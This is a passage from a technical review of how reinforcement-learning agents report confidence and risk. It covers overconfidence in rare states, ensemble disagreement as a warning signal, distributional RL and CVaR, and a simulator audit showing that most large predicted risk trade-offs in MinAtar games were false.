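Confidence collapse is easier to see in the ECE than overconfidence in rare states because collapse affects more states. If an agent reports 50% confidence on 2,000 of 10,000 recommendations and is right on 90% of them, those recommendations add 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to the ECE, about fifteen times as much as the rare bin above. A developer who tunes an agent to lower its ECE therefore has a strong incentive to remove collapse and almost none to remove overconfidence in rare states.

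### What each failure costs the operator

Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time unaided, knows this, and follows the agent only when its confidence is higher than hers. If the agent reports 95% confidence in rare states where it is right 40% of the time, she always follows it and makes 60 errors per 100 states instead of the 20 she would have made alone, so overconfidence causes 40 extra errors. If the agent's confidence instead collapses to 50% in states where it is right 90% of the time, she rejects its advice and makes 20 errors per 100 states instead of 10, so disuse causes 10 extra errors.

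In this example, overconfidence causes four times as many extra errors per state as confidence collapse, but collapse can easily affect more than four times as many states. A collapse over 2,000 recommendations would cause 200 extra errors, compared with 40 from overconfidence in the 100 rare states.

These totals treat all errors alike. Let a wrong recommendation cost $c_A$ if the operator follows it, and let a wrong plan of her own cost $c_H$. If the agent is right with probability $p$ and she is right with probability $h$, following is cheaper when

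$$(1-p)\,c_A < (1-h)\,c_H$$

The extra cost per 100 states then depends heavily on the two kinds of error:

| Cost of each error | Overconfidence (95% stated, 40% right) | Collapse (50% stated, 90% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: $c_A = 1$, $c_H = 1$ | 40 | 10 |
| Agent's errors worse: $c_A = 3$, $c_H = 1$ | 160 | −10 |
| Operator's errors worse: $c_A = 1$, $c_H = 3$ | 0 | 50 |

The second row might describe an agent whose bad switching actions cut off customers, while the operator's mistakes mostly waste money on unnecessary changes to generation. Collapse then saves money, because a 10% chance of the agent's error is worse than a 20% chance of hers. Comparing the two confidence figures is therefore the right rule only if the two errors cost the same. If $c_A$ is three times $c_H$, she should follow the agent only when its confidence is above 93%.

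The example assumes that the operator is as accurate in rare states as elsewhere. If she were right only half the time in rare states, overconfidence would cause 10 extra errors per 100 states instead of 40, with all errors weighted equally.

### How many cases a check needs

To estimate a success rate $p$ to within $d$, with the usual 95% confidence interval, an analyst needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

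independent cases. For a success rate of 90% and a margin of 5 points, that is 138 cases. If the state arises once in 100 decisions, the analyst has to log about 13,800 decisions, which takes 48 days at one every five minutes. If it arises once in 10,000, the log has to cover 13 years. Cases from the same storm are not independent, so the real requirement is higher.

A very large gap takes far fewer cases to find. An agent with a true success rate of 95% has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding in six or fewer of ten cases. For an agent with a 40% success rate, that chance is about 95%. Ten rare cases would therefore usually reveal the gap for the agent in the first table, but only if somebody already knows which states to group together. If the rare 1% consists of 50 equally common kinds of state, each kind arises about once in 5,000 decisions, so collecting ten cases of one kind takes about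 50,000 decisions. A simulator can produce rare states on demand, but only the kinds that somebody thought to simulate.

### Why estimates are too high where data is scarce

A value network returns a number for every state and action, including those it has no data on. Many such networks use ReLU units, which make the output piecewise linear, so outside the data the output tends to continue the trend at the edge of the data. Suppose the log contains generator settings between 40% and 60% of capacity, and the value rises from 8 to 10 over that range. The network may then predict 14 at full capacity, even if that setting would overload a line.

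*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), from LG AI Research and KAIST, trained value networks on logged data from simulated robots, then identified the action with the highest predicted value in each state. On the one-legged Hopper, logged actions averaged 62% of the largest possible size, while the highest-valued actions averaged 95%. On three other datasets, logged actions averaged 81–84% and the highest-valued actions 98–99%. Layer normalisation, a standard technique that limits how large the predictions can get, barely changed these averages. The networks thus predicted the highest values for actions near the edge of the allowed range, where data was scarcest. The comparison doesn't measure how wrong those predictions were.

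Taking the maximum of several estimates adds overconfidence, even if the individual estimates are unbiased. Suppose ten switching actions each have an 80% chance of success, and the agent recommends the one with the highest estimate. In a common state, where the estimates typically miss by 2 points, the highest of the ten averages 83%. In a rare state, where they miss by 10 points, it averages about 95%. The agent therefore reports its highest confidence where its estimates are least accurate. This overestimation, called the *optimizer's curse*, grows with the number of options. With independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of ten estimates is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations, and the highest of 405, the number of actions on the 14-substation test grid, by about three. Errors from a single network are usually correlated, which weakens the effect. For a simple one-decision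 task, *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the overestimation that grows with reward noise and the number of actions.

The same maximum appears during training. Q-learning, a common method for learning action values, moves each estimate towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $Q(s',a')$ is the current estimate for action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the maximum selects an optimistic error, and the target then passes it back to earlier states. An agent that learns by acting will sooner or later try the overvalued action and correct the estimate. In a rare state it gets few chances to do so, and an agent that learns only from a fixed log gets none unless the log happens to contain that action.

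There is strong evidence that overestimation persists in practice. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) measured it in 57 Atari games. Double DQN, a popular remedy, selects the best next action with one copy of the network and evaluates it with an older copy. It still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Training two value functions against each other reduced overestimation in 42 games, but giving them separate networks often led to underestimation. Because the paper averaged over all the states in each completed test episode, its results don't show whether overestimation is worse in rare states, as the theory predicts.

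### Ensemble disagreement as a signal

Disagreement among separately trained networks is a natural way to tell rare states from common ones. The networks start from different random weights, and training makes their answers similar where data is plentiful, but they can still differ elsewhere. *UNIQ* (2026) uses this disagreement to make value estimates more cautious and describes it as a reliable signal in unfamiliar regions.

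*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) compared the return distributions predicted by several value networks for a reinforcement-learning agent that controls storage, generators and transformers on a simulated distribution network. Disagreement between the value networks separated unfamiliar episodes from familiar ones well, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 depending on the number of value networks. Among unfamiliar episodes, disagreement also had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reward the agent lost relative to a reference policy (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation).

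Networks with the same design and the same data can also make the same mistake. If five networks all continue the rising line from the generator example, all five predict about 14, and their agreement makes the prediction look reliable. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict how a T-shaped block moves when a simulated robot pushes it, then changed the simulated world partway through 200 runs. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement between the networks fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm that fired in 5% of normal runs fired in only 2% of slippery ones. When they shoved the block without warning, disagreement did not change at first, but two steps later it had fallen to 0.74 times its normal level.

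To find the reason, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier video frames with copies of the current one, which removed all visible motion. The prediction error hardly changed, even on the slippery floor. A separate classifier could partly distinguish the two floors from the same frames (AUROC 0.77), so the frames contained information that the predictors did not use. On the training floor, the block moved only while the robot pushed it, so learning to use the block's speed would have improved predictions little there. A more varied ensemble would probably not help, because its members would also benefit little from using motion during training.

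This result comes from one task and an ensemble of three members that received only about 5% of the original model's training steps, though the original model ignored motion too. The robot planned with its predictors and did not learn from rewards. Still, model-based reinforcement-learning agents use disagreement between predictors in the same way, and the explanation doesn't depend on how the robot chooses actions.

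The grid and robot results probably differ because the tests changed different things. Zhang altered the agent's measurements or the day's demand, sunshine and prices, all of which the networks receive as inputs. The slippery floor altered what happens after a given input. Zhang mentions ageing cables as a cause of unfamiliar conditions, but the test scenarios didn't change the grid's physical behaviour. An operator could reasonably expect disagreement among the networks to flag a strange load profile, but not a line whose real limit has dropped without any sensor reporting it. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) similarly warns that a driving agent's ensemble that predicts only what the car can observe may agree even when another vehicle is hidden from view.

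Long simulated rollouts can also make an agent overconfident. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of model behind Dreamer, an agent that learns from images and practises in futures that its own model generates. On four simulated movement tasks, they started 50-step rollouts in states where five predictors disagreed strongly. Disagreement soon fell to normal levels because the rollouts drifted back towards familiar situations. The real simulator, given the same actions, reached different states, and the gap kept growing. The model also predicted higher rewards than those actions earned. A confidence figure based on such rollouts would be too high, and the low disagreement would make it look reliable. Berger and colleagues used disagreement to pick the unfamiliar states, so they could not have found states in which the predictors wrongly agreed from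 the start.

Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their own model, where disagreement kept rising over 50 steps. But the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by the fifteenth step. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar decline away from the training data. Disagreement among five predictors had a rank correlation of 0.678 with later error in states typical of the task, and an inconclusive 0.027 in states reached by random actions.

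Training can also make an ensemble's members agree. Many methods train all the value networks towards one shared target, often a deliberately pessimistic one. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) argues that sharing a target can make value estimates optimistic when they were meant to be pessimistic, and that each network should have its own target.

The difference between the predicted and actual next observation is a more dependable signal, but it is only available one step later. On the slippery floor, this difference doubled. It comes too late to warn the operator about the first bad recommendation, but it can be used to lower the agent's confidence in the next one.

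### Why confidence collapses

Two other kinds of "collapse" in reinforcement learning make an agent look more certain. *Entropy collapse* happens during training, when a policy puts nearly all its probability on a few actions too early and stops exploring. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) contrasts it with entropy explosion, in which the policy becomes too random to learn well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model trained on mathematics came to assign higher probability to both its right and wrong answers, with a smaller gap between them. Settings that pushed entropy lower strengthened both effects. Entropy collapse therefore tends to go with overconfidence and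 weaker discrimination.

The other kind is a loss of ensemble diversity, in which the members' predictions converge and their disagreement disappears, even in states with little training data. To prevent this, Zhang adds a term to the training objective that rewards the value networks for predicting different average returns.

Confidence collapse can start when a system takes an unfamiliar state as a sign that it will perform badly. A grid agent may never have encountered a public holiday with demand so low that no line comes near its limit, yet almost any action would be safe in that state. A detector that lowers confidence whenever the state looks unusual would lower it here for no good reason. Khan and Šiljak's lighting test gives a small example of this problem. Changing the brightness raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did, even though the physics stayed the same.

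Zhang's experiment gives the best evidence from a reinforcement-learning agent. Four standard novelty detectors recognised unfamiliar episodes almost as well as the ensemble, with AUROCs of about 0.97. But their scores had rank correlations between −0.22 and −0.16 with the lost reward, so the agent did not do worst in the strangest episodes. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports similar results for a robot policy that succeeded in 40.3% of its runs. Five novelty detectors predicted its failures with a balanced accuracy of 0.54 to 0.64 on familiar tasks and 0.55 to 0.70 on new ones, where 0.5 is chance. These figures show that novelty is a weak guide to failure. They don't show how often confidence would have been too low, because balanced accuracy counts missed failures as well as false alarms.

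Disagreement can also rise in every state at once. Suppose it ranged from 1 to 3 in training, and the agent reports low confidence above 4. If new sensors shift every reading slightly, disagreement might range from 5 to 9, and the agent would report low confidence in every state. If the order is still informative, with the agent failing more often at 9 than at 5, recalibration on recent data could restore useful confidence figures. In Zhang's tests, disagreement rose in every unfamiliar condition, and its correlation with lost reward suggests that the order remained largely informative. However, Zhang did not convert disagreement into a stated probability, so this is only indirect evidence about confidence collapse.

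The closest thing to a direct demonstration comes from robots trained to imitate people, not from reinforcement learning. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, set alarm thresholds using successful runs in familiar conditions. If conditions stay the same, conformal prediction limits how often such thresholds flag a new successful run. In simulation, the thresholds still worked well after the camera moved by 10 centimetres. Most detectors did worse on real robots that had to fold a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it or wipe up a spill with a towel of a new colour. Some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones.

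Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better. But such runs are difficult to collect for a rare state, and a threshold from another system is no substitute. *UNIQ* notes that the scale of disagreement depends on the task, and Zhang had to set a separate threshold for each trained ensemble. Even then, a conventional controller took over in 61.5% to 75.8% of test episodes, depending on the threshold.

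A threshold can do harm even if the detector behind it is good. Suppose that, across the 10,000 recommendations in the first table, a detector catches 90 of the 100 rare states and wrongly flags 5% of the common ones. Whenever the detector fires, the agent reports 50% confidence and the operator relies on her own judgement. She avoids 36 errors in the 90 rare states. But the detector also flags 495 common states, where the agent is right 95.6% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, so she makes 77 extra errors there. The net effect is 41 more errors. If errors in rare and common states are equally harmful, the detector is worth using only if it flags fewer than about 2.3% of common states. If an error in a rare state is more than about twice as harmful as one in a common state, the detector is worth using even at the 5% rate.

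## Simulator audits of the risks that agents predict

In a simulator, a researcher can check the risk an agent predicted for a particular state by saving that state, restarting from it thousands of times and counting the outcomes. A control-room log doesn't allow this check because it contains each situation only once. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, ran such restarts with agents that play small video games. The agents predicted differences in risk between pairs of actions, and most of the largest differences turned out not to exist.

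### Learning a distribution of returns

The agents use *distributional reinforcement learning*, in which a network predicts the whole distribution of returns for each action and not only the average. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, made it a general method for deep networks. If $Z(s,a)$ is the random return after action $a$ in state $s$, then

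$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

where the sign means that both sides have the same distribution. Training moves the prediction for each state towards the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The second prediction is also an estimate, so the network has to "learn a guess from a guess", a phrase Bellemare and colleagues borrow from a textbook.

Prasad audited three algorithms, which differ in how they represent the distribution of returns. C51, by Bellemare and colleagues, has a fixed list of possible returns and learns a probability for each. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which fixes a set of equal probabilities and learns the return to assign to each. Suppose an action returns 0 one time in ten and 10 otherwise. C51 should learn a probability of 10% for 0 and 90%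 for 10, while QR-DQN with ten quantiles should put one at 0 and nine at 10. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced IQN, whose network takes any probability as an input and outputs the return at that quantile.

QR-DQN and IQN learn quantiles by penalising errors unequally. For the quantile at level $\tau$, the loss per unit of error is $\tau$ when the outcome is above the estimate and $1-\tau$ when it is below. At the 90% level, an outcome above the estimate is penalised nine times as heavily as one equally far below it, so the estimate converges to the value that only 10% of outcomes exceed.

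Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, repeated exact updates bring the predicted distribution of returns closer to the true one. While the policy is changing, only the predicted average is guaranteed to approach its true value. If two actions have the same average return but one is riskier, the agent may switch back and forth between them, which changes the predicted spread for every earlier state but not the average. Agents change their policies throughout training, so the theory gives little assurance about their predictions of risk.

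### Conditional value at risk

A common way to turn a distribution of returns into one measure of risk is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. It is the average return in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z \le F_Z^{-1}(\alpha)\big]$$

Here $F_Z^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the return at quantile $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 recorded runs, CVaR is the average return of the ten worst runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) computes it this way for costs, where the worst runs have the highest cost. An agent can choose the action with the best CVaR instead of the best average, or a monitoring system can raise an alarm when CVaR falls too low. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), for example, uses a driving agent's predicted distribution to estimate the risk in different traffic situations.

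CVaR, like a value estimate, is measured in units of return, not as a probability of failure. Similarly, according to *EigenSafe* (2025), the safety scores that common methods learn for robots do not inherently correspond to the actual probability of staying safe.

Errors in the predicted distribution also matter more when the risk measure covers only the extreme tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that if the predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of $\delta$, the error in CVaR over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\alpha}$. This bound is $3.2\delta$ for the worst tenth of cases and $10\delta$ for the worst hundredth.

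An agent's prediction may be unable to represent very rare events. Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) point out in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that a list of $M$ equally weighted returns can only represent probabilities that are multiples of $1/M$. With 51 quantiles, a blackout with a 0.5% probability is either missing from the prediction or appears with a probability of at least about 2%.

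### How the audit works

Prasad looked for states where the network predicts a trade-off, meaning that one action is better in good cases and the other is better in bad cases. Suppose a grid agent predicts four equally likely returns for each of two actions:

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute current | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| Reduce generation | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7.5 |
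| Absolute difference | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Rerouting has a higher average outcome than reducing generation, but its worst quarter of outcomes is much worse. The better choice depends on whether the operator cares more about the average or about avoiding the worst outcomes.

The average absolute difference between matching quantiles, which is 3 here, is the *1-Wasserstein distance*. Part of it comes from the difference between the averages, and subtracting that part leaves the *excess Wasserstein gap*:

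$$\Delta(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\theta_i(s,a_1)-\theta_i(s,a_2)\big| \;-\; |\mu_1-\mu_2|$$

where $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ quantiles and $\mu$ the average. In the example, the gap is $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. If the second row read 1, 5, 9 and 13, rerouting would be better by 1 at every quantile, and the gap would be $1 - 1 = 0$. Prasad proves that the gap is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. Any risk measure that prefers higher returns to lower ones then ranks the actions the same way.

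The gap does not measure errors that affect both actions equally. If the network predicts that two actions are safe when both usually end in a blackout, the gap can still be zero. The audit therefore tests predictions of relative risk and would not detect an agent that is equally overconfident about all its options.

For each trained agent, the audit went as follows:

1. Let the agent play, with 5% random actions, until it has visited 2,000 distinct states. In each state, compute the predicted gap between the two actions with the highest predicted averages.
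2. Rank the states by gap and pick 49 of them, seven from each of seven bands. The top two bands cover the top 2% of the ranking.
3. Save copies of the game at up to 16 visits to each chosen state.
4. For each of the two actions, run 2,000 rollouts. Each one restarts a saved copy with new random numbers, takes the action and then follows the agent's policy until the game ends or 1,000 steps have passed.
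5. Compute the gap from the actual returns and compare it with the prediction.

A measured gap is never exactly zero, so Prasad used two statistical tests. The first confirms a trade-off if the measured gap is larger than the gaps between random halves of a single action's rollouts, which can only be noise. The second refutes a prediction that exceeds the 97.5th percentile of the measured gap, which Prasad found by recomputing the gap many times on resampled rollouts. Prasad also corrected for multiple testing, aiming to keep false findings to about 10% of all findings in each game. If a trade-off is real but the network overestimates it, the audit can both confirm the trade-off and refute its predicted size.

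### Most of the largest predicted trade-offs were false

Prasad trained 33 agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Each game had five QR-DQN agents, three C51 agents and three IQN agents. The games involve chance because objects appear at random and actions are "sticky", meaning the game has a 10% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

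| | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN: refuted, top 2% | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| QR-DQN: refuted, other states | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| C51: refuted, top 2% | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| C51: refuted, other states | 10% | 16% | 5% |
| IQN: refuted, top 2% | 64% | 79% | 40% |
| IQN: refuted, other states | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Confirmed, all three algorithms | 0 of 539 | 0 of 539 | 0 of 539 |

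After correction for multiple testing, the audit did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. The average correlation between predicted and measured gaps was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every combination of algorithm and game.

The clearest failures came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle. In some states the ball was already lost and all 2,000 rollouts ended with the same return, yet the network predicted a trade-off of up to 0.44. Such states made up 14 of the 70 that QR-DQN ranked highest in Breakout.

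Refutations fell steeply below the top 2%, but this doesn't necessarily mean the smaller predictions were better, because a small prediction may lie within the measurement error and so be hard to refute. To see how much of the pattern came from size alone, Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predicted gaps among its audited states and repeated the tests. In the top 2%, the shuffled predictions failed 81% of the time and the real ones 79%, so the networks matched their largest predicted trade-offs to states no better than chance would have.

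Prasad concludes that when the agent plays its preferred actions, these games contain no trade-offs as large as the networks predict. If the true gap is close to zero everywhere, no prediction can correlate strongly with it, so the near-zero correlations are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem. The audit shows a high rate of false alarms, but it can't show whether the networks would miss real trade-offs in a game that had them.

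### A control environment with known risks

Because the audit had confirmed nothing, it could have been at fault rather than the agents. To test this, Prasad built a ten-step corridor in which the agent chooses between a safe action and a gamble at each step. The safe action always earns 0.5. The gamble earns $0.5 + g$ or $0.5 - g$ with equal probability, where $g$ varies from 0 to 2 along the corridor and is visible to the agent. Both actions earn 0.5 on average, so every gamble with $g$ above 0 is a real trade-off of known size.

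The same audit of three QR-DQN agents confirmed trade-offs in 143 of 147 states (97%). In the other four, $g$ was 0, so no trade-off existed. Predicted and measured gaps correlated at 0.92, and the action with the better predicted CVaR was the safer one at least 99% of the time. In a harder version with $g$ between 0 and 0.4, the audit still confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at every level of $g$, including 0.05.

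This rules out a simple lack of statistical power and shows that QR-DQN can learn risk in some conditions. But the corridor is much easier than the games, because the agent observes the size of each gamble and its outcome is immediate. On a power grid, the risk in a switching action may depend on several later events that the agent can't observe when it makes its recommendation. Prasad acknowledges having no environment with known answers for faint risks that arise from such dynamics.

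### What happens when someone follows the advice

Prasad also used the rollouts to test decisions. In the top 2% of states, two actions sometimes had clearly different true CVaRs. For those states, Prasad compared two rules: choose the action with the better predicted CVaR, or ignore risk and choose the one with the better predicted average. *Regret* is the amount of true CVaR that a rule gave up compared with always choosing the safer action. These are the results for $\alpha = 0.1$:

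| | States | Safer action chosen: by CVaR / by average | Regret: by CVaR / by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 27 | 81% / 44% | 0.20 / 1.36 |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 35 | 34% / 63% | 0.65 / 0.30 |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 27 | 52% / 48% | 0.20 / 0.26 |
| C51, Breakout | 17 | 65% / 71% | 0.45 / 0.10 |
| C51, Seaquest | 18 | 28% / 56% | 0.67 / 0.20 |
| C51, Asterix | 14 | 36% / 57% | 0.48 / 0.24 |

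QR-DQN's risk advice was useful in Breakout and harmful in Seaquest. C51's advice was worse than ignoring risk in all three games. IQN's advice helped in Breakout (79% against 42%), was close to chance in Seaquest and was harmful in Asterix (47% against 73%). Prasad found no rule that a user could apply to predict whether an agent's advice would help in a given game.

The samples are small. QR-DQN's result in Seaquest, 12 of 35, has a 95% interval of about 21% to 51%, so by itself it could be due to chance. The evidence that the advice was worse than chance is stronger at $\alpha = 0.25$, where QR-DQN picked the safer action only 24% of the time ($p = 0.0008$).

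The advice worked in Breakout even though the audit had found no trade-offs there, probably because the network had ranked the two actions' averages in the wrong order. If the safer action had really combined a much better worst tenth with a lower average, the measured gap would have been large enough for the audit to confirm. So in most of these states the safer action was likely better on average too, and the low end of the predicted distribution happened to rank the two actions more accurately than the predicted average did. The networks' predictions therefore contained some useful information about risk in at least one game.

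### Where the false trade-offs come from

The false trade-offs seem to come from training rather than poor play. In Breakout, the refutation rate among QR-DQN's top predictions was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, while the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across all 33 agents, score and refutation rate had a rank correlation of −0.07. When Prasad gave the same state to agents that differed from the original only in their random seed, they typically predicted a trade-off just 3.8% as large. If the game itself had produced the trade-off, these agents should have predicted it too.

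This fits the proof by Clements and colleagues that the spread of a single network's predictions mixes randomness in the environment with the network's own lack of knowledge. Ranking states by predicted trade-off then puts those with the largest prediction errors at the top, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. An operator who first checked the states the agent marks as riskiest would see its least reliable predictions.

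Prasad suspects that the failures arise because all three algorithms learn from their own predictions while the policy changes and a neural network generalizes across states. This explanation is plausible and matches the gap in the theory for changing policies. In a separate check, the network could fit the true distributions when trained on them directly, so its design is not the obstacle. But the agents in the corridor also learned from their own predictions and did well, so combining these factors can't be sufficient for failure. The audit didn't vary them one at a time.

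### Three repairs that did not work

The first attempted fix was risk-sensitive training. Prasad trained QR-DQN agents to choose actions by CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ instead of by average return. They played well, but the audit refuted 88–98% of their top predictions and confirmed none. Such an agent chooses actions using the low end of its predicted return distribution, but it still learns that distribution from its own earlier predictions, so relying more on the low end does not make it more accurate.

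Averaging five networks helped a little. The refutation rate for the top predictions fell from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the error differs between networks, since averaging cancels such errors. It can't add knowledge that none of the five has, and the correlation with the measured gaps stayed between −0.11 and 0.14. (Prasad averaged the networks' predictions and did not use their disagreement as a warning.)

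Finally, Prasad recalibrated the predictions with an isotonic map from predicted to measured gaps. In the corridor, the audit refuted none of the recalibrated predictions, and they still indicated 98–99% of the real trade-offs. In the three games, the only map that reduced refutations shrank the top predictions to 12–22% of their original size, and the recalibrated predictions no longer indicated any real trade-off.

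For example, suppose a network predicts a gap of 0.4 in half the states and 0.1 in the other half, while the true gap averages 0.02 in both. The best non-decreasing map replaces both predictions with 0.02. The new predictions pass a calibration check, but they are as uninformative as the grid agent's 80% confidence in every recommendation.

Prasad takes this to mean that the information about risk is missing from the network, not just badly scaled. The experiment supports that interpretation for the size of the predicted trade-offs. But in games with almost no real trade-offs, predicting almost none is nearly correct, so the failure of recalibration there doesn't establish that the networks would be uninformative where real trade-offs exist. A classifier using 13 features of the predicted distribution's shape identified false predictions no better than the size of the prediction alone (AUROC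 0.92 for both).

### Two errors that gave convincing but false audits

Prasad's first two attempts at the audit gave wrong answers. In the first, every saved copy of the game included the state of its random-number generator. Each restart replayed the same "random" events, so all 2,000 rollouts had the same outcome. The environment appeared to have no randomness, and every predicted risk appeared to be false. There was no error message, and Prasad noticed the problem only because a game in which objects should appear at random had become predictable.

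This mistake is easy to make because copying the generator is sometimes correct. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a training method that branches off from saved states, deliberately saves the generator so that each branch continues the original random sequence. Finding which earlier step caused a failure requires replaying a run exactly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), replays from identical snapshots that lacked the generator's position diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 states at one rate of random tool failures and in 20 of 24 at another. Restoring the position removed every divergence. For an estimate of risk, the right procedure is to restore the saved state and then draw new random numbers for everything that follows, as *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) sets out.

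The second error made false predictions look true. The gap counts differences in either direction, so random differences between two samples from the same distribution don't average out to zero. In one highly variable Breakout state where the true gap was zero, 200 rollouts per sample gave an average gap of about 0.07, and one gap in twenty exceeded about 0.22. Prasad had counted any gap above 0.05 as real, and so confirmed two thirds of the predictions on the basis of noise alone. The final audit uses 2,000 rollouts, which makes the noise about 3.2 times smaller because it shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts. The audit also compares each state's gap with that state's own noise level instead of a fixed threshold.

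### Other comparisons with simulated returns

Haußmann and Kandemir provide a partly independent check. They trained agents on four simulated robot tasks, froze the policies and compared the predicted distributions with the returns from actual rollouts. For IQN, one of several methods they tested, the results were:

| | Predicted spread ÷ actual spread | Returns inside the 80% interval | Same, after correcting the average |
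|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 | 5% | 97% |
| Walker2d | 4.9 | 46% | 100% |
| Hopper | 11.2 | 24% | 100% |
| Ant | 1.2 | 27% | 85% |

The intervals were too wide and in the wrong place. An operator shown one of these 80% intervals would find the outcome outside it more than half the time. Haußmann and Kandemir attribute the shifted averages to a training method that deliberately uses the lower of two value estimates, so the poor coverage may not apply to agents trained differently. The excessive spread fits Prasad's results better, because it remains after the average is corrected. Unlike the excess gap, this comparison tests the prediction for each action separately, but it doesn't test whether the agent ranks two actions correctly by risk.

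*Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Groom, Darvariu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for the same algorithms. On small problems with known answers, IQN and C51 reproduced distributions with two, three and four peaks fairly accurately. Both also chose the right action in every state when the choice depended on the 90th percentile of returns, and found the policy with the best CVaR in a machine-replacement problem. However, the networks in these tests learned from fresh samples of the true returns, not from their own predictions. The results agree with Prasad's finding that the networks can represent risk correctly when the training data contain it.

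Comparisons of this kind can also fail if predictions and rollouts come from different policies. *Value Flows* (2025) compared its own method with C51 on a simulated robot task and found that C51 predicted a noisy distribution with several false peaks, while its own prediction closely resembled the true one. Groom and colleagues used the same task but trained every method on one frozen policy and measured that policy's returns. The order reversed, with C51 having the smallest error of the five methods (12.2) and Value Flows the largest (54.2). Groom and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison mixed the accuracy of the predictions with differences between the policies.

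### How far the audit reaches

Prasad's audit has one author, and its main results come from three small games. Prasad tried to extend it to full Atari games with two agents that other people had trained. The audit refuted all 14 top predictions in Breakout but only 2 of 14 in Seaquest, where the predictions were too small to test. Both agents had trained without sticky actions, which Prasad added for the audit, so their predictions could not have reflected them. Prasad does not count the Atari test as an independent replication. The code, the trained agents and the raw returns are public, and the main experiments cost less than $9 in computing time, so other researchers could repeat them. Prasad also left out several methods that might do better, including the conformal intervals of Gan and colleagues.

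The method's largest practical limit is that it needs a simulator that can restart from any state. Grid agents usually train in one, so the method could work for them, but it would compare their predictions with the simulator's probabilities rather than those of the real grid. If the simulator leaves out a kind of equipment failure, an agent that ignores that failure would still pass the audit.

Rare failures also take many more rollouts to measure. If an action causes a blackout once in 1,000 cases, 2,000 rollouts contain two blackouts on average and have about a 14% chance of containing none. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the amount of simulation needed by sampling more heavily from the steps that most affect the tail. On a simple cliff-walking task, the method had a mean squared error 76% lower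 than complete rollouts with the same number of simulated steps. It requires a simulator that can sample steps individually.

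## Benchmark tests of language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language-model agent acts by writing text, some of which calls tools such as a search engine or a database. It can also state its confidence. On a benchmark with known answers, researchers can compare that confidence with whether the agent was correct, without the simulator restarts that Prasad needed. Training rewards many of these agents only for correct answers, which can make them more accurate but leave their confidence too high or even raise it.

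### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves out

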